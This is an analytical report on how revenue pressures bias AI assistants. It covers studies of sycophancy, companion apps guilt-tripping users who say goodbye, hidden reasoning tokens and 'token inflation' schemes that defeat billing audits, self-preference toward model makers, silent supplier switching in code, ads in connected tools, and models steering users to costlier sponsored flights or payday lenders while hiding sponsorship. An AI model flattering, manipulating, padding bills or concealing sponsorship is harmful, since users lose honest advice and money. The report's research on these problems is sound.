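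Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them. Those whose chatbot took their side were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and reported being 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

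The 13% figure bears most directly on revenue, but participants only stated whether they intended to return, and nobody checked whether they did. The critical chatbot used for comparison was also harsh. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues under the same title, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 13% may therefore reflect dislike of being scolded as much as a preference for flattery. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

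The experiments also involved only brief conversations. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who was not involved, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. *Characterizing the spiral* cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is only a correlation, and people with delusions may have more to say anyway.

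Participants described the flattering and the critical chatbots as objective equally often, so they apparently didn't notice the bias. That weakens the argument that paying customers keep a company honest. Flattery may even earn the kind of trust that an ad-free pledge is supposed to justify. Reducing flattery doesn't seem technically hard. Stanford University reports that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. It is less clear whether a company would accept slightly lower ratings in exchange.

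### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some products go beyond flattery and pressure users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers coded whether the app's reply to each goodbye was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving.

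| App | Carried ads | Sold premium features | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The two apps that sold premium features but carried no ads still responded manipulatively more than a quarter of the time, so the absence of advertisers didn't prevent this behaviour. Six apps are too few to show which source of revenue is worse. Chai had the lowest rate among the commercial apps, even though it carried ads. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and its purpose may explain its result better than its funding does.

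It is also unclear whether any of the companies intended this. De Freitas and colleagues infer a motive because the apps earn more when people stay. But Character.ai and PolyBuzz host millions of characters, many written by users, so a clingy goodbye could come from the character's script.

The researchers then tested the tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. When the bot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages when it wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra messages. The researchers coded 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and participants repeated that they wanted to leave in about three-quarters of them.

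Replies that keep users chatting longer don't necessarily make them renew. In another experiment, 1,137 people read the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app, from 0 to 100. A neutral farewell scored 46. A needy reply scored 70, and one in which the bot grabbed the user's arm scored 74, so using them would hurt a company that depends on renewals. But the curiosity hook, which kept people longest, scored 43, no worse than the neutral farewell. Subscribers seem likely to cancel over crude pressure but miss subtler pressure.

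These findings don't transfer easily to ChatGPT or Claude, which the study left out. Companion apps sell a relationship, and those with ads earn money from each extra minute. A company that charges a flat monthly fee for its assistant earns nothing directly from another 82 seconds of conversation.

### Usage limits and upgrades

A company that sells several plans earns more when users outgrow the cheap one, so it has an incentive to set limits that people reach in the middle of something important and to reserve its best model for more expensive plans. In the model by Ji and colleagues, a less attractive middle plan makes customers willing to pay more for the top one, which gives the company a related reason to hold back quality.

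Anthropic's plans show how a flat fee can turn into metered billing. According to Claude Fast's independent guide, *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), the more expensive Max plans have included the Claude Fable 5 model since 20 July 2026, for up to half of a user's weekly allowance. To use this stronger model, subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits on top of their subscription, at the same rates developers pay for text. Anthropic can also change its usage limits, and Rijo notes that its share filing lists such changes among the risks for businesses that rely on Claude.

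Revenue from upgrades could bias an assistant's answers. If long replies use up a user's allowance faster, a wordy model sends more people to the upgrade page. A product team that tests versions of the model to increase upgrades might keep a wordier one without asking why it performed better. The model could also recommend its maker's own plans, an instance of the wider problem of companies favouring their own products.

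These effects are plausible, but nobody appears to have measured whether pressure to sell upgrades has changed an assistant's answers. Companies also have a commercial reason not to make the free or cheap plan worse, since most people judge an assistant by that plan and a company that degrades it risks losing future subscribers to a competitor. Users can at least see limits and upgrade banners, and can leave if they resent them.

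### Paying for text the customer can't see

Usage-based pricing gives the company a more direct reason to make answers longer. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies charge for that text too. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that customers never see the raw reasoning. At most they get a summary written by a different model, and the number of tokens billed doesn't match the text they receive. Customers can't switch reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, but they can ask for less effort or set a strict cap on output.

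This example uses the prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the $10 and $50 listed for GPT-6 Astra in the September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Pricing*. It assumes a 500-token question, 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 300-token answer. The ten-to-one ratio of reasoning to answer comes from an illustration in a forum thread started by meharaz733, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. The ratio is realistic for many tasks, since *CoIn* (2025), a paper on auditing such bills, reports that the reasoning is often more than ten times as long as the answer.

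| Case | Hidden tokens | Visible tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 300 | 13.6 cents | 17.0 cents |
| Answer twice as long | 3,000 | 600 | 14.8 cents | 18.5 cents |
| Reasoning twice as long | 6,000 | 300 | 25.6 cents | 32.0 cents |

Doubling the visible answer adds 9% to the Fable bill, while doubling the hidden reasoning adds 88%. The incentive to inflate the bill is therefore strongest in the reasoning, which the customer can't read. Genuine reasoning uses computing power that the company has to pay for. If computing takes 48% of revenue, as it recently did across Anthropic's business, the company would keep about 6 of the extra 12 cents from doubling the reasoning. It would keep all 12 if it billed for tokens that the model never produced.

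*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for a provider increasing the number of hidden tokens on the bill without necessarily improving the answer. The crudest method is to report a false count, which would be fraud. A subtler one is to let the model reason for longer than the task needs. This is hard to define, because more reasoning does improve answers to difficult questions, and a company could set the default a little high in good faith.

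Researchers have proposed ways to check the bills, with limited success. *CoIn* describes a way for customers to validate the token count without reading the reasoning. *Token Inflation* (2026) then showed that a dishonest provider could defeat this method by reusing or inventing plausible reasoning, which inflated the count by 1,469% on average without detection. A statistical check also missed a net inflation of about 51%, even when the full reasoning was visible. The paper concludes that more transparency can't guarantee an accurate count while the provider controls the evidence.

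*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines only a service's responses, so it doesn't rely on the provider's evidence. The tester pushes the model to write at length and sees how the output changes. If the service has already pushed its model in the same way, the second push has less effect. Seven of 15 real services behaved as if something had already inflated their output. This is the most worrying result on billing, but it isn't proof, because a naturally wordy model might respond in much the same way. None of this research shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has padded a bill.

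### Flat fees and careful buyers

Flat-fee plans create the opposite incentive. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks only questions like the one in the example. At 48% of the listed price, each question costs the company about 6.5 cents, so roughly 300 questions, or ten a day, use up the fee. After that, the company loses money on every reply. It would save money by giving shorter answers, using less reasoning or quietly switching to a cheaper model. This incentive protects the subscriber from padding, but it isn't neutral either, because a question about a rash may deserve more analysis than the company would prefer to provide.

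Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 both to subscribers and to customers who pay by the token. Training the model to give needlessly long answers would bring in more money from per-token customers but make subscribers more expensive to serve. The two incentives partly cancel out in training, though the company could still choose different settings for each product.

Business customers also discourage padding, because they can compare what a finished job costs. A company that can't verify its token count can still see whether one supplier fixes a software bug for $3 and another for $5. AI companies compete on cost per task. According to Rijo, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra achieved stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, and that its estimated cost per task was lower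 than earlier models' despite a higher price per token. These are the companies' own figures, but a company trying to inflate its bills would be unlikely to advertise shorter output.

Some businesses watch their AI spending more carefully than others. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes businesses in June 2026 questioning their bills and considering cheaper models. It also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

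Measuring results works best when a task has a clear end point, such as when code passes its tests. Personal advice rarely has one. Someone who asks whether to leave a job or a marriage may not know for years whether the answer was good. Until then, they can tell the company only whether they liked it.

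## Favouring the maker and its business partners

Someone who asks Claude whether to buy Anthropic's shares, or asks ChatGPT which assistant to subscribe to, is getting advice about a company from that company's own product. An ad-free pledge doesn't cover this, because the answer can be biased without an advertiser's involvement. Researchers have found that models from several companies tend to favour themselves, their makers or their makers' products, which is called self-preference. The effect is mostly small in realistic questions, and some models don't show it. There is much less evidence on whether assistants also favour their makers' investors and suppliers.

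### Three possible causes

A company could create the preference deliberately by training the model to speak well of its products, or by instructing it to do so in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before each conversation.

The preference could also be a side effect of teaching a model who it is. Anthropic trains Claude to know that it is Claude, that Anthropic made it and that it should be good. This training might also give Claude a favourable view of Anthropic, even if nobody wanted that.

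A model could instead favour a brand because it appears often in the training text. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, notes that models inherit the statistics of the web pages they learn from. A model trained on thousands of tutorials for Amazon's cloud and few for a smaller competitor's will tend to suggest Amazon's, whoever made the model.

The user gets the same biased advice in all three cases, but only deliberate design involves a company misleading people on purpose. Some experiments can help tell the causes apart.

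| Experiment | Deliberate design | Side effect of identity | Brand frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that a rival made it | Preference may stay or disappear | Preference moves to the rival | Preference stays |
| Tell the model that an invented company made it | No preference for that company | Preference for that company | No preference for that company |
| Put the same question to models from several makers | Models may favour their own makers | Models may favour their own makers | Models favour the same well-known brands |

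Deliberate design is the hardest to confirm or rule out from outside, because a company could train a model to behave in any of these ways.

### Telling a model that it is a different model

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic word-association task, the model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of the names after each word. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each favoured itself in 87% to 98% of its answers, compared with about 50% for an even-handed model.

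When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, the preference vanished, with scores of 51% and 53%. They attributed this to the website's system prompt, which apparently begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, while the API adds no such line. Without that line, GPT-4o answered "Claude 2.0" when asked which version of Claude it was.

Because of this gap, the researchers could assign the model a true or false identity with one line in the system prompt. The table shows the share of answers that favoured the model's real maker over a rival. In the last column, the prompt identified the model as the rival's.

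| Model and comparison | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

How often a brand appears in the training text can't explain these reversals, because that text was the same in both columns. The models even favoured an invented company, Ramp AI, when the prompt said it had made them. The reversals are also unlikely to be deliberate, since OpenAI has no reason to train GPT-4o to favour Google whenever it is told it is Gemini. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the preference comes from the identity the model is given.

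Fame still had some influence. In comparisons of chief executives, Google's Sundar Pichai beat Sam Altman and Dario Amodei every time, whichever model the prompt named.

A model told "You are Gemini" may just be playing a part. Lehr and colleagues tested this by also telling the models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely changed the results. That makes role-play less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model could play a loyal Gemini that considers itself fair.

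Word association is also very different from advice, so the researchers posed as managers with decisions to make. In one case, a hospital wanted a medical chatbot's safety rated on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was correctly told that it was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told that it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Similar tests covered security software and a job candidate who had praised one of the models. In 20 of the 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity.

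The gaps were often less than a quarter of a point, so they would matter mainly when two products are otherwise close. The main paper reports the identity swap for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models but not for Claude, so it doesn't show why Claude favoured itself on the website.

### Realistic questions, and a model that leaned against its maker

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on questions people might really ask. In one test, the user is thinking of investing in a named AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In another, the user shares a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that tags a company, then asks how likely it is that *any* company will use language models to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks) by 2035.

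The company's name shouldn't affect either forecast. The researchers put each of six company names into three wordings of each question and collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination. The table shows how the average forecast changed, in percentage points, when the question named the model's own maker instead of another company.

| Model | Bubble bursts (lower favours the company) | AGI from language models (higher favours the company) |
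|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.5 lower | 3.2 higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 lower | Similar to Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 lower | Much smaller rise |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | No consistent change | No change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 higher | 3.9 lower |

All three Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, the GPT models were neutral, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In its reasoning about the bubble, Gemini sometimes singled out Google and mentioned the risk that AI could reduce Google's income from search ads. Its lean on the AGI question came mainly from one of the three wordings, so it may not be a stable trait. Still, it counts against the idea that Google trained Gemini to promote the company at every opportunity.

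The bubble results may have an innocent explanation, since a model might take the question to be about the company the user wants to invest in. Betley and colleagues accept that this happened in some answers. That explanation doesn't apply to the AGI results, because the AGI question explicitly covers every company.

The job-offer test is the most troubling for users. A user with an interesting job has an offer of better-paid but duller work at another company, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited "Crafting a Job", a paper about how employees can reshape their work, in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user already worked there. The paper makes a dull job seem less of a drawback. Claude also described it as more favourable to leaving the current job when Anthropic had made the offer.

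A user could check every citation and find nothing wrong, because the bias lies partly in which papers Claude includes. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, but in only 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. The other models almost never mentioned one. In this test too, the GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

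The fourth test matters to businesses that use one AI model to evaluate others. The researchers gave coding agents a file of answers, all written by one model but randomly labelled as the work of different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and those labelled "GPT-4o" 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general chat questions but not on proofs. Telling both agents to load only the questions and answers, not the labels, removed the bias.

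The differences between makers suggest that how often a brand appears in training data isn't the whole explanation, since these companies train on much of the same public web. But the researchers changed the company in the question, not the model's identity, so their results can't show whether the behaviour is a side effect or deliberate. The researchers think pro-Anthropic behaviour is unlikely to be intended.

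These tests are also a poor basis for ranking the companies. The researchers developed most of them on Claude models and tended to keep the ones on which Claude showed bias, so other tasks might reveal more bias in GPT or Gemini. All the tests predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models, and newer models generally showed less bias than older ones.

### Code assistants that change the user's supplier

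When an assistant writes software, its choice of supplier can leave the user with a monthly bill for years. *The Invisible Hand* reports that one of its researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool, and Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service.

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 17,014 programming requests. Five of the seven leaned towards Amazon when writing new code for 15 kinds of task that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support. Gemini preferred Google in eight of the 15. Llama, Meta's model, also preferred Google to Amazon.

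The researchers then gave the models code that already used a particular service. The models silently replaced it in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. Most of the switches happened when the models were debugging code or translating it into another programming language. In a small user study, 87% of participants accepted the code without directly noticing the change.

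Google received the largest share of these replacements, 14.9%, compared with 2.1% for Amazon. The other new suppliers varied widely and included makers of free software, so a switch didn't always cost the user money. Models replaced Microsoft's services most often.

How often a brand appears in the training data probably explains much of this. Models from unrelated companies also favoured Amazon, and Meta had no obvious reason to promote Google. But the models' recommendations don't closely follow market share. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%, yet in code for cloud hosting the models used Amazon's services more than 30% of the time and Microsoft's only 2%. The amount of online tutorials and sample code for a service may not match its sales, and Google may have trained Gemini on more examples of its own services. Zhang and colleagues say they can't determine the cause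 without access to the training data.

The results also offer a rough check on whether models favour their makers' investors. Claude favoured Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, but so did GPT-4o. OpenAI's models rarely chose services from Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's largest outside investor. In these older models, investment doesn't predict which supplier a model recommends.

Users can reduce the switching with a precise instruction. On a smaller set of requests, chosen to include many that cause switches, telling Claude to use the original service cut its switching rate from 33.4% to 7.4%. Asking it to be fair and objective raised the rate to 41.7%.

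### What ties Anthropic to the cloud companies

Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, but they also compete with it through their own models, Gemini and Nova. Anthropic acknowledges in its share filing that Google, Amazon and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

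Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes these amounts whether or not it uses the computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a further minimum of $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The three minimums make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure that Anthropic has signed for. Google's minimum does not include a further supply of its chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

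Anthropic also depends on these companies for sales. Customers who bought Claude through the three companies' cloud marketplaces provided about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the companies keep a fee on those sales. Google also has some financial leverage. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

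None of these arrangements gives Anthropic an obvious reward for each recommendation. If a start-up chooses Amazon's cloud on Claude's advice, Anthropic still owes Amazon the same minimum. If the start-up then buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic pays a fee that it would avoid by selling directly. The stronger motive is to keep its suppliers happy. Anthropic warns investors, Lichtenberg notes, that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of Anthropic's competitors, ahead of Anthropic's. A company in that position wouldn't want its assistant telling thousands of businesses to leave Amazon.

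This motive could affect advice on which cloud provider or chips to use, whether to buy shares in Amazon or Google's parent company, or how strong a competition case against either company is. Comparing Claude's treatment of Amazon and Google might reveal nothing, because Anthropic needs both. A bias would more likely show up as Claude describing all three large cloud providers more favourably than a smaller one with no ties to Anthropic. Testers would have to allow for the big brands' fame, for instance by checking whether models from companies without ties to the large providers give the same advice.

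Anthropic's ties to its investors and suppliers create a conflict of interest, but none of these three studies shows that Claude favours a company because of such ties. Zhang and colleagues tested a Claude model that predates the 2026 commitments by more than a year, and the other two studies examined how models treat themselves and their makers.

### The companies' own rules

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules on how far a model should serve its maker. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), as Betley and colleagues quote it, says that Claude generally shouldn't "privilege Anthropic's interests" when working out how to help users or operators (the businesses that build on Claude).

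OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Betley and colleagues report that it rules out treating OpenAI's revenue, or selling users upgrades, as a goal in itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as a commitment about the company's intention to "optimize model responses for user benefit and not revenue". It also promises that OpenAI will never use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to "intentionally compromise objectivity".

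Claude fell short of Anthropic's rule in the tests, because changing its reading list when Anthropic is the one hiring privileges Anthropic's interests, even if only slightly. This doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the rule in bad faith. The constitution itself may contribute to the problem, since it discusses Anthropic's mission and describes Claude as "central to Anthropic's commercial success". Betley and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such passages might develop a concern for the company that affects its answers, despite the instruction not to let this happen. If they are right, Anthropic could reduce the bias by changing how it explains itself to Claude, but nobody has yet tested that by training otherwise identical models with and without those passages.

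The GPT results fit OpenAI's rule better, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not favour OpenAI in the forecasts or the career advice. But OpenAI's commitments concern what the company intends, which a model's answers can't confirm. They also don't rule out unintended bias. In the experiments by Lehr and colleagues, a line telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT restored its self-preference. OpenAI could use such a line just to tell the model its name and still keep its promise, because it wouldn't be compromising objectivity intentionally.

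The passage from Claude's constitution mentions only Anthropic's own interests, so it doesn't clearly cover Amazon's or Google's. Anthropic could fix this by adding that Claude should give no special treatment to Anthropic's investors, suppliers and resellers either. The results for the existing rule suggest that Anthropic would also have to test whether Claude complied.

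## Purchases, connected tools and businesses that build on the model

Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic itself. Even without such influence, and even if Anthropic sells no ads, an ordinary seller such as a shoe shop or a hotel can use money to affect an assistant's answers. This can happen when the assistant handles a purchase, when the user connects an outside tool, and when another business builds its own product on the model.

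### From a question to a payment

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find and order wide-fit running shoes for under $150. The table lists the steps in this example of agentic commerce and shows where a seller's money could enter.

| Step | What the assistant does | How money could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Asks about distance, terrain and features | It asks about a feature that only a paying brand offers |
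| Search | Looks through a product catalogue | Shops pay a fee to be listed |
| Ranking | Picks a few pairs and puts them in order | Preferred partners move up |
| Description | Explains its choice | Paying brands get warmer wording |
| Checkout | Places the order | The assistant's maker earns a commission |
| Payment | Charges a card or digital wallet | A payment company pays to be the default |

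*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a possible and easily overlooked route for commercial influence, the questions an assistant asks before it recommends a product, though only with simulated shoppers. If the assistant asks whether the user would like running shoes with a carbon plate in the sole, and only a sponsor sells them in the user's price range, a "yes" makes the sponsored pair look like the user's own idea.

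If every shop paid the same commission, the assistant's maker would have no motive to favour a particular seller, but it would still have a motive to recommend buying something and to recommend expensive products. At a rate of 4%, it would earn $6 on a $150 pair of shoes, $3.20 on an $80 pair, and nothing if the assistant told the user to keep their old ones.

OpenAI has charged such a fee. It confirmed a rate of 4% for Shopify merchants whose customers completed a purchase inside ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* reported that merchants had to opt in to channels that charged a fee, but that the products of those who didn't could still appear in answers with a link to their own shop. Merchants were therefore paying for the checkout, not for a mention, but OpenAI still stood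 to earn more when ChatGPT recommended a shop that had opted in. The fee has probably ended, since *Agentic Commerce* (2026), a paper by the investment firm Activant Capital, reports that OpenAI closed the checkout within six months of its September 2025 launch and now sends shoppers to retailers' own sites.

Anthropic and Perplexity have disclosed less about fees on purchases. Anthropic rules out payment for recommending a connected app, but it doesn't rule out taking a share of what users buy through one. Perplexity's documentation presents its shopping results as "not sponsored", according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. That covers how results are ranked, but Perplexity doesn't appear to have published whether merchants pay it when someone uses Instant Buy, its checkout. In June 2026, according to Activant Capital, Instant Buy worked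 only for merchants connected to PayPal's checkout system. A business partnership can therefore limit where users can buy, even if nobody pays for a better ranking.

The assistant may also shop on a website that sells ads. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, in a simulated shop. The model bought the best product every time until the researchers added slots labelled as sponsored near the top of the search results. It then bought the best product only 63.3% of the time. When the researchers moved a worse product into one of these slots, the model bought it in 48 of 60 attempts, up from none. In a real shop, the brand would pay the shop, and the assistant's maker would earn nothing and might not know about the payment.

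An agent that reasons for longer may be less influenced by a listing's position. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that AI agents inspect more listings than people do and are affected less by a low rank. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they were set to lower effort.

Asking the buyer to approve the order doesn't solve this problem. In October 2026 Shopify added a tool that lets outside agents search a catalogue of more than a billion products and prepare a purchase for the buyer to approve, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. Approval protects buyers from orders they don't want, but it doesn't show them which products the agent passed over.

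### Ads inside connected tools

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. The outside service runs a server, which sends the assistant a list of its tools and the information each one needs. When a user asks for shoes, the model picks a tool and fills in the details, such as "wide running shoes, under $150". The server's reply then goes into the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes its answer.

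An ad in that reply reaches the model as text, like the rest of the reply. If the server lists a paid product first and marks it "[Sponsored]", the model may mention the product without the label. The user would then see what looks like an ordinary recommendation in an app that carries no ads.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how common ads are in connected tools. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. They found evidence of ads on 579 of these, or 0.57%. On 226 of the 579, ads appeared in replies to test queries, while the rest only described advertising in their instructions or tool descriptions. The researchers also read the code of 122,656 packages that people install on their own computers and found 52 that served ads.

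Most ads that the servers' owners placed were affiliate links, which pay the owner a commission if someone buys. An owner can attach such a link to a product the server would have returned anyway, so the link may not change the advice. A sponsored item is more likely to change it, because the owner adds the item to the results. The researchers attributed only 197 ads on nine servers to this kind of placement.

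Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The servers adapted their ads to the request. Repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, but a query on the same subject from someone who wanted to buy returned substantially different ones.

The rate of 0.57% is only partly reassuring. Pouryousef and colleagues counted servers rather than how much people used them, so a travel service with millions of users counts as much as an abandoned hobby project. They also couldn't inspect 159,724 addresses that required credentials, and the two largest directories of servers blocked their software. They included Claude's own directory of connectors but don't report a separate figure for it, the figure a Claude user would most want.

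They didn't test how models responded to the ads they found. Earlier experiments that they summarise suggest that agents are less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". The *CAVEAT* result seems to conflict with this, but the product in that case gained a better position along with its label. If labels do make agents less likely to choose an item, a server's owner has a reason to omit the labels.

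An ad in a connected tool could put Anthropic in breach of its pledge even if no one pays Anthropic for it. If the tool returns a paid product placement and Claude repeats it, that looks like one of the unrequested placements the pledge rules out. Anthropic could reply that the user chose to connect the tool, but a user who connects a travel app hasn't asked for paid listings.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag for every ad in a tool's reply, stating who the advertiser is, why the ad was shown and where its link leads. The app would display the tag itself, whatever the model wrote. Anthropic controls the Claude app, so it could start showing such tags without waiting for other AI companies. The scheme depends on server operators declaring their ads honestly, though the app could catch some undeclared ads by checking links for affiliate codes.

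### Businesses that build on Claude

A shopper might talk to Claude on a retailer's website without knowing it, and Anthropic's pledge doesn't clearly cover people who use Claude through another company's product.

Anthropic courts operators. In September 2026 it released a blueprint, with ready-made code, for retailers who want a shopping agent built on Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Commerce Agent Blueprint With Visa and Mastercard* reported that Shopify and Priceline already ran live agents on the technology. The blueprint includes no checkout or ad system, leaving both to retailers and their partners. *Running the Claude Commerce Agent on WooCommerce* (Banerjee, 2026) explains that WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, adapted the code so that merchants would stay "at the helm" of their catalogue and checkout.

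According to PYMNTS, Anthropic tells retailers that carts are up to 35% larger with these agents and that shoppers are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Retailers benefit from larger carts, but a person looking for shoes isn't trying to buy more. Some of the increase may come from people finding what they need faster, but the figures don't distinguish that from successful selling.

Few people would expect a shop's own assistant to recommend a competitor, so users are more likely to be misled on a site that appears to compare sellers, such as a travel agency. Anthropic could address this in its usage policy, the rules that businesses accept when they use its models. The version that took effect in September 2025 prohibited fraud and deception and required customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they were AI, but that disclosure doesn't tell a traveller which airline paid for the advice.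 Anthropic published a new version in 2026, and a duty to disclose sponsorship would fit there. Claude's constitution already gives some protection, since it lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does but not turn it against its users. It is debatable, though, whether recommending a more expensive flight counts as turning Claude against a user.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when an operator asks them to promote particular companies. They gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant, with a system prompt asking them to prioritise sponsoring airlines. The request was worded as a suggestion, so a model could decline without disobeying. In the main test, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. In another, the user asked to book a particular flight, and the researchers checked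 whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, they asked a general assistant to promote payday lenders where this was "necessary for the user's benefit", then had a user in financial trouble ask for advice.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it mentioned the sponsored alternative | Recommended a payday lender |
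|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

The flight figures are averages over richer and poorer users and, where the researchers varied it, over different amounts of reasoning. Claude did best on the two recommendations and worst on disclosure. It is unclear how often Claude raised the sponsored alternative, because the paper gives 28% to 50% in its text but 56% to 90% in its detailed results. No model behaved well in every test. GPT-5.1 never advertised a sponsored study service when a student asked for help with a maths problem, but Claude did in 25% of its answers.

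The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1% on average) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). The richer users hadn't asked for a more expensive flight, and the extra money went to an airline and a booking site, which weakens the argument that charging richer people more is fair.

Better instructions don't always help. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended more, often at rates above 90%. An operator with good intentions therefore has to test whether telling its assistant to put customers first works.

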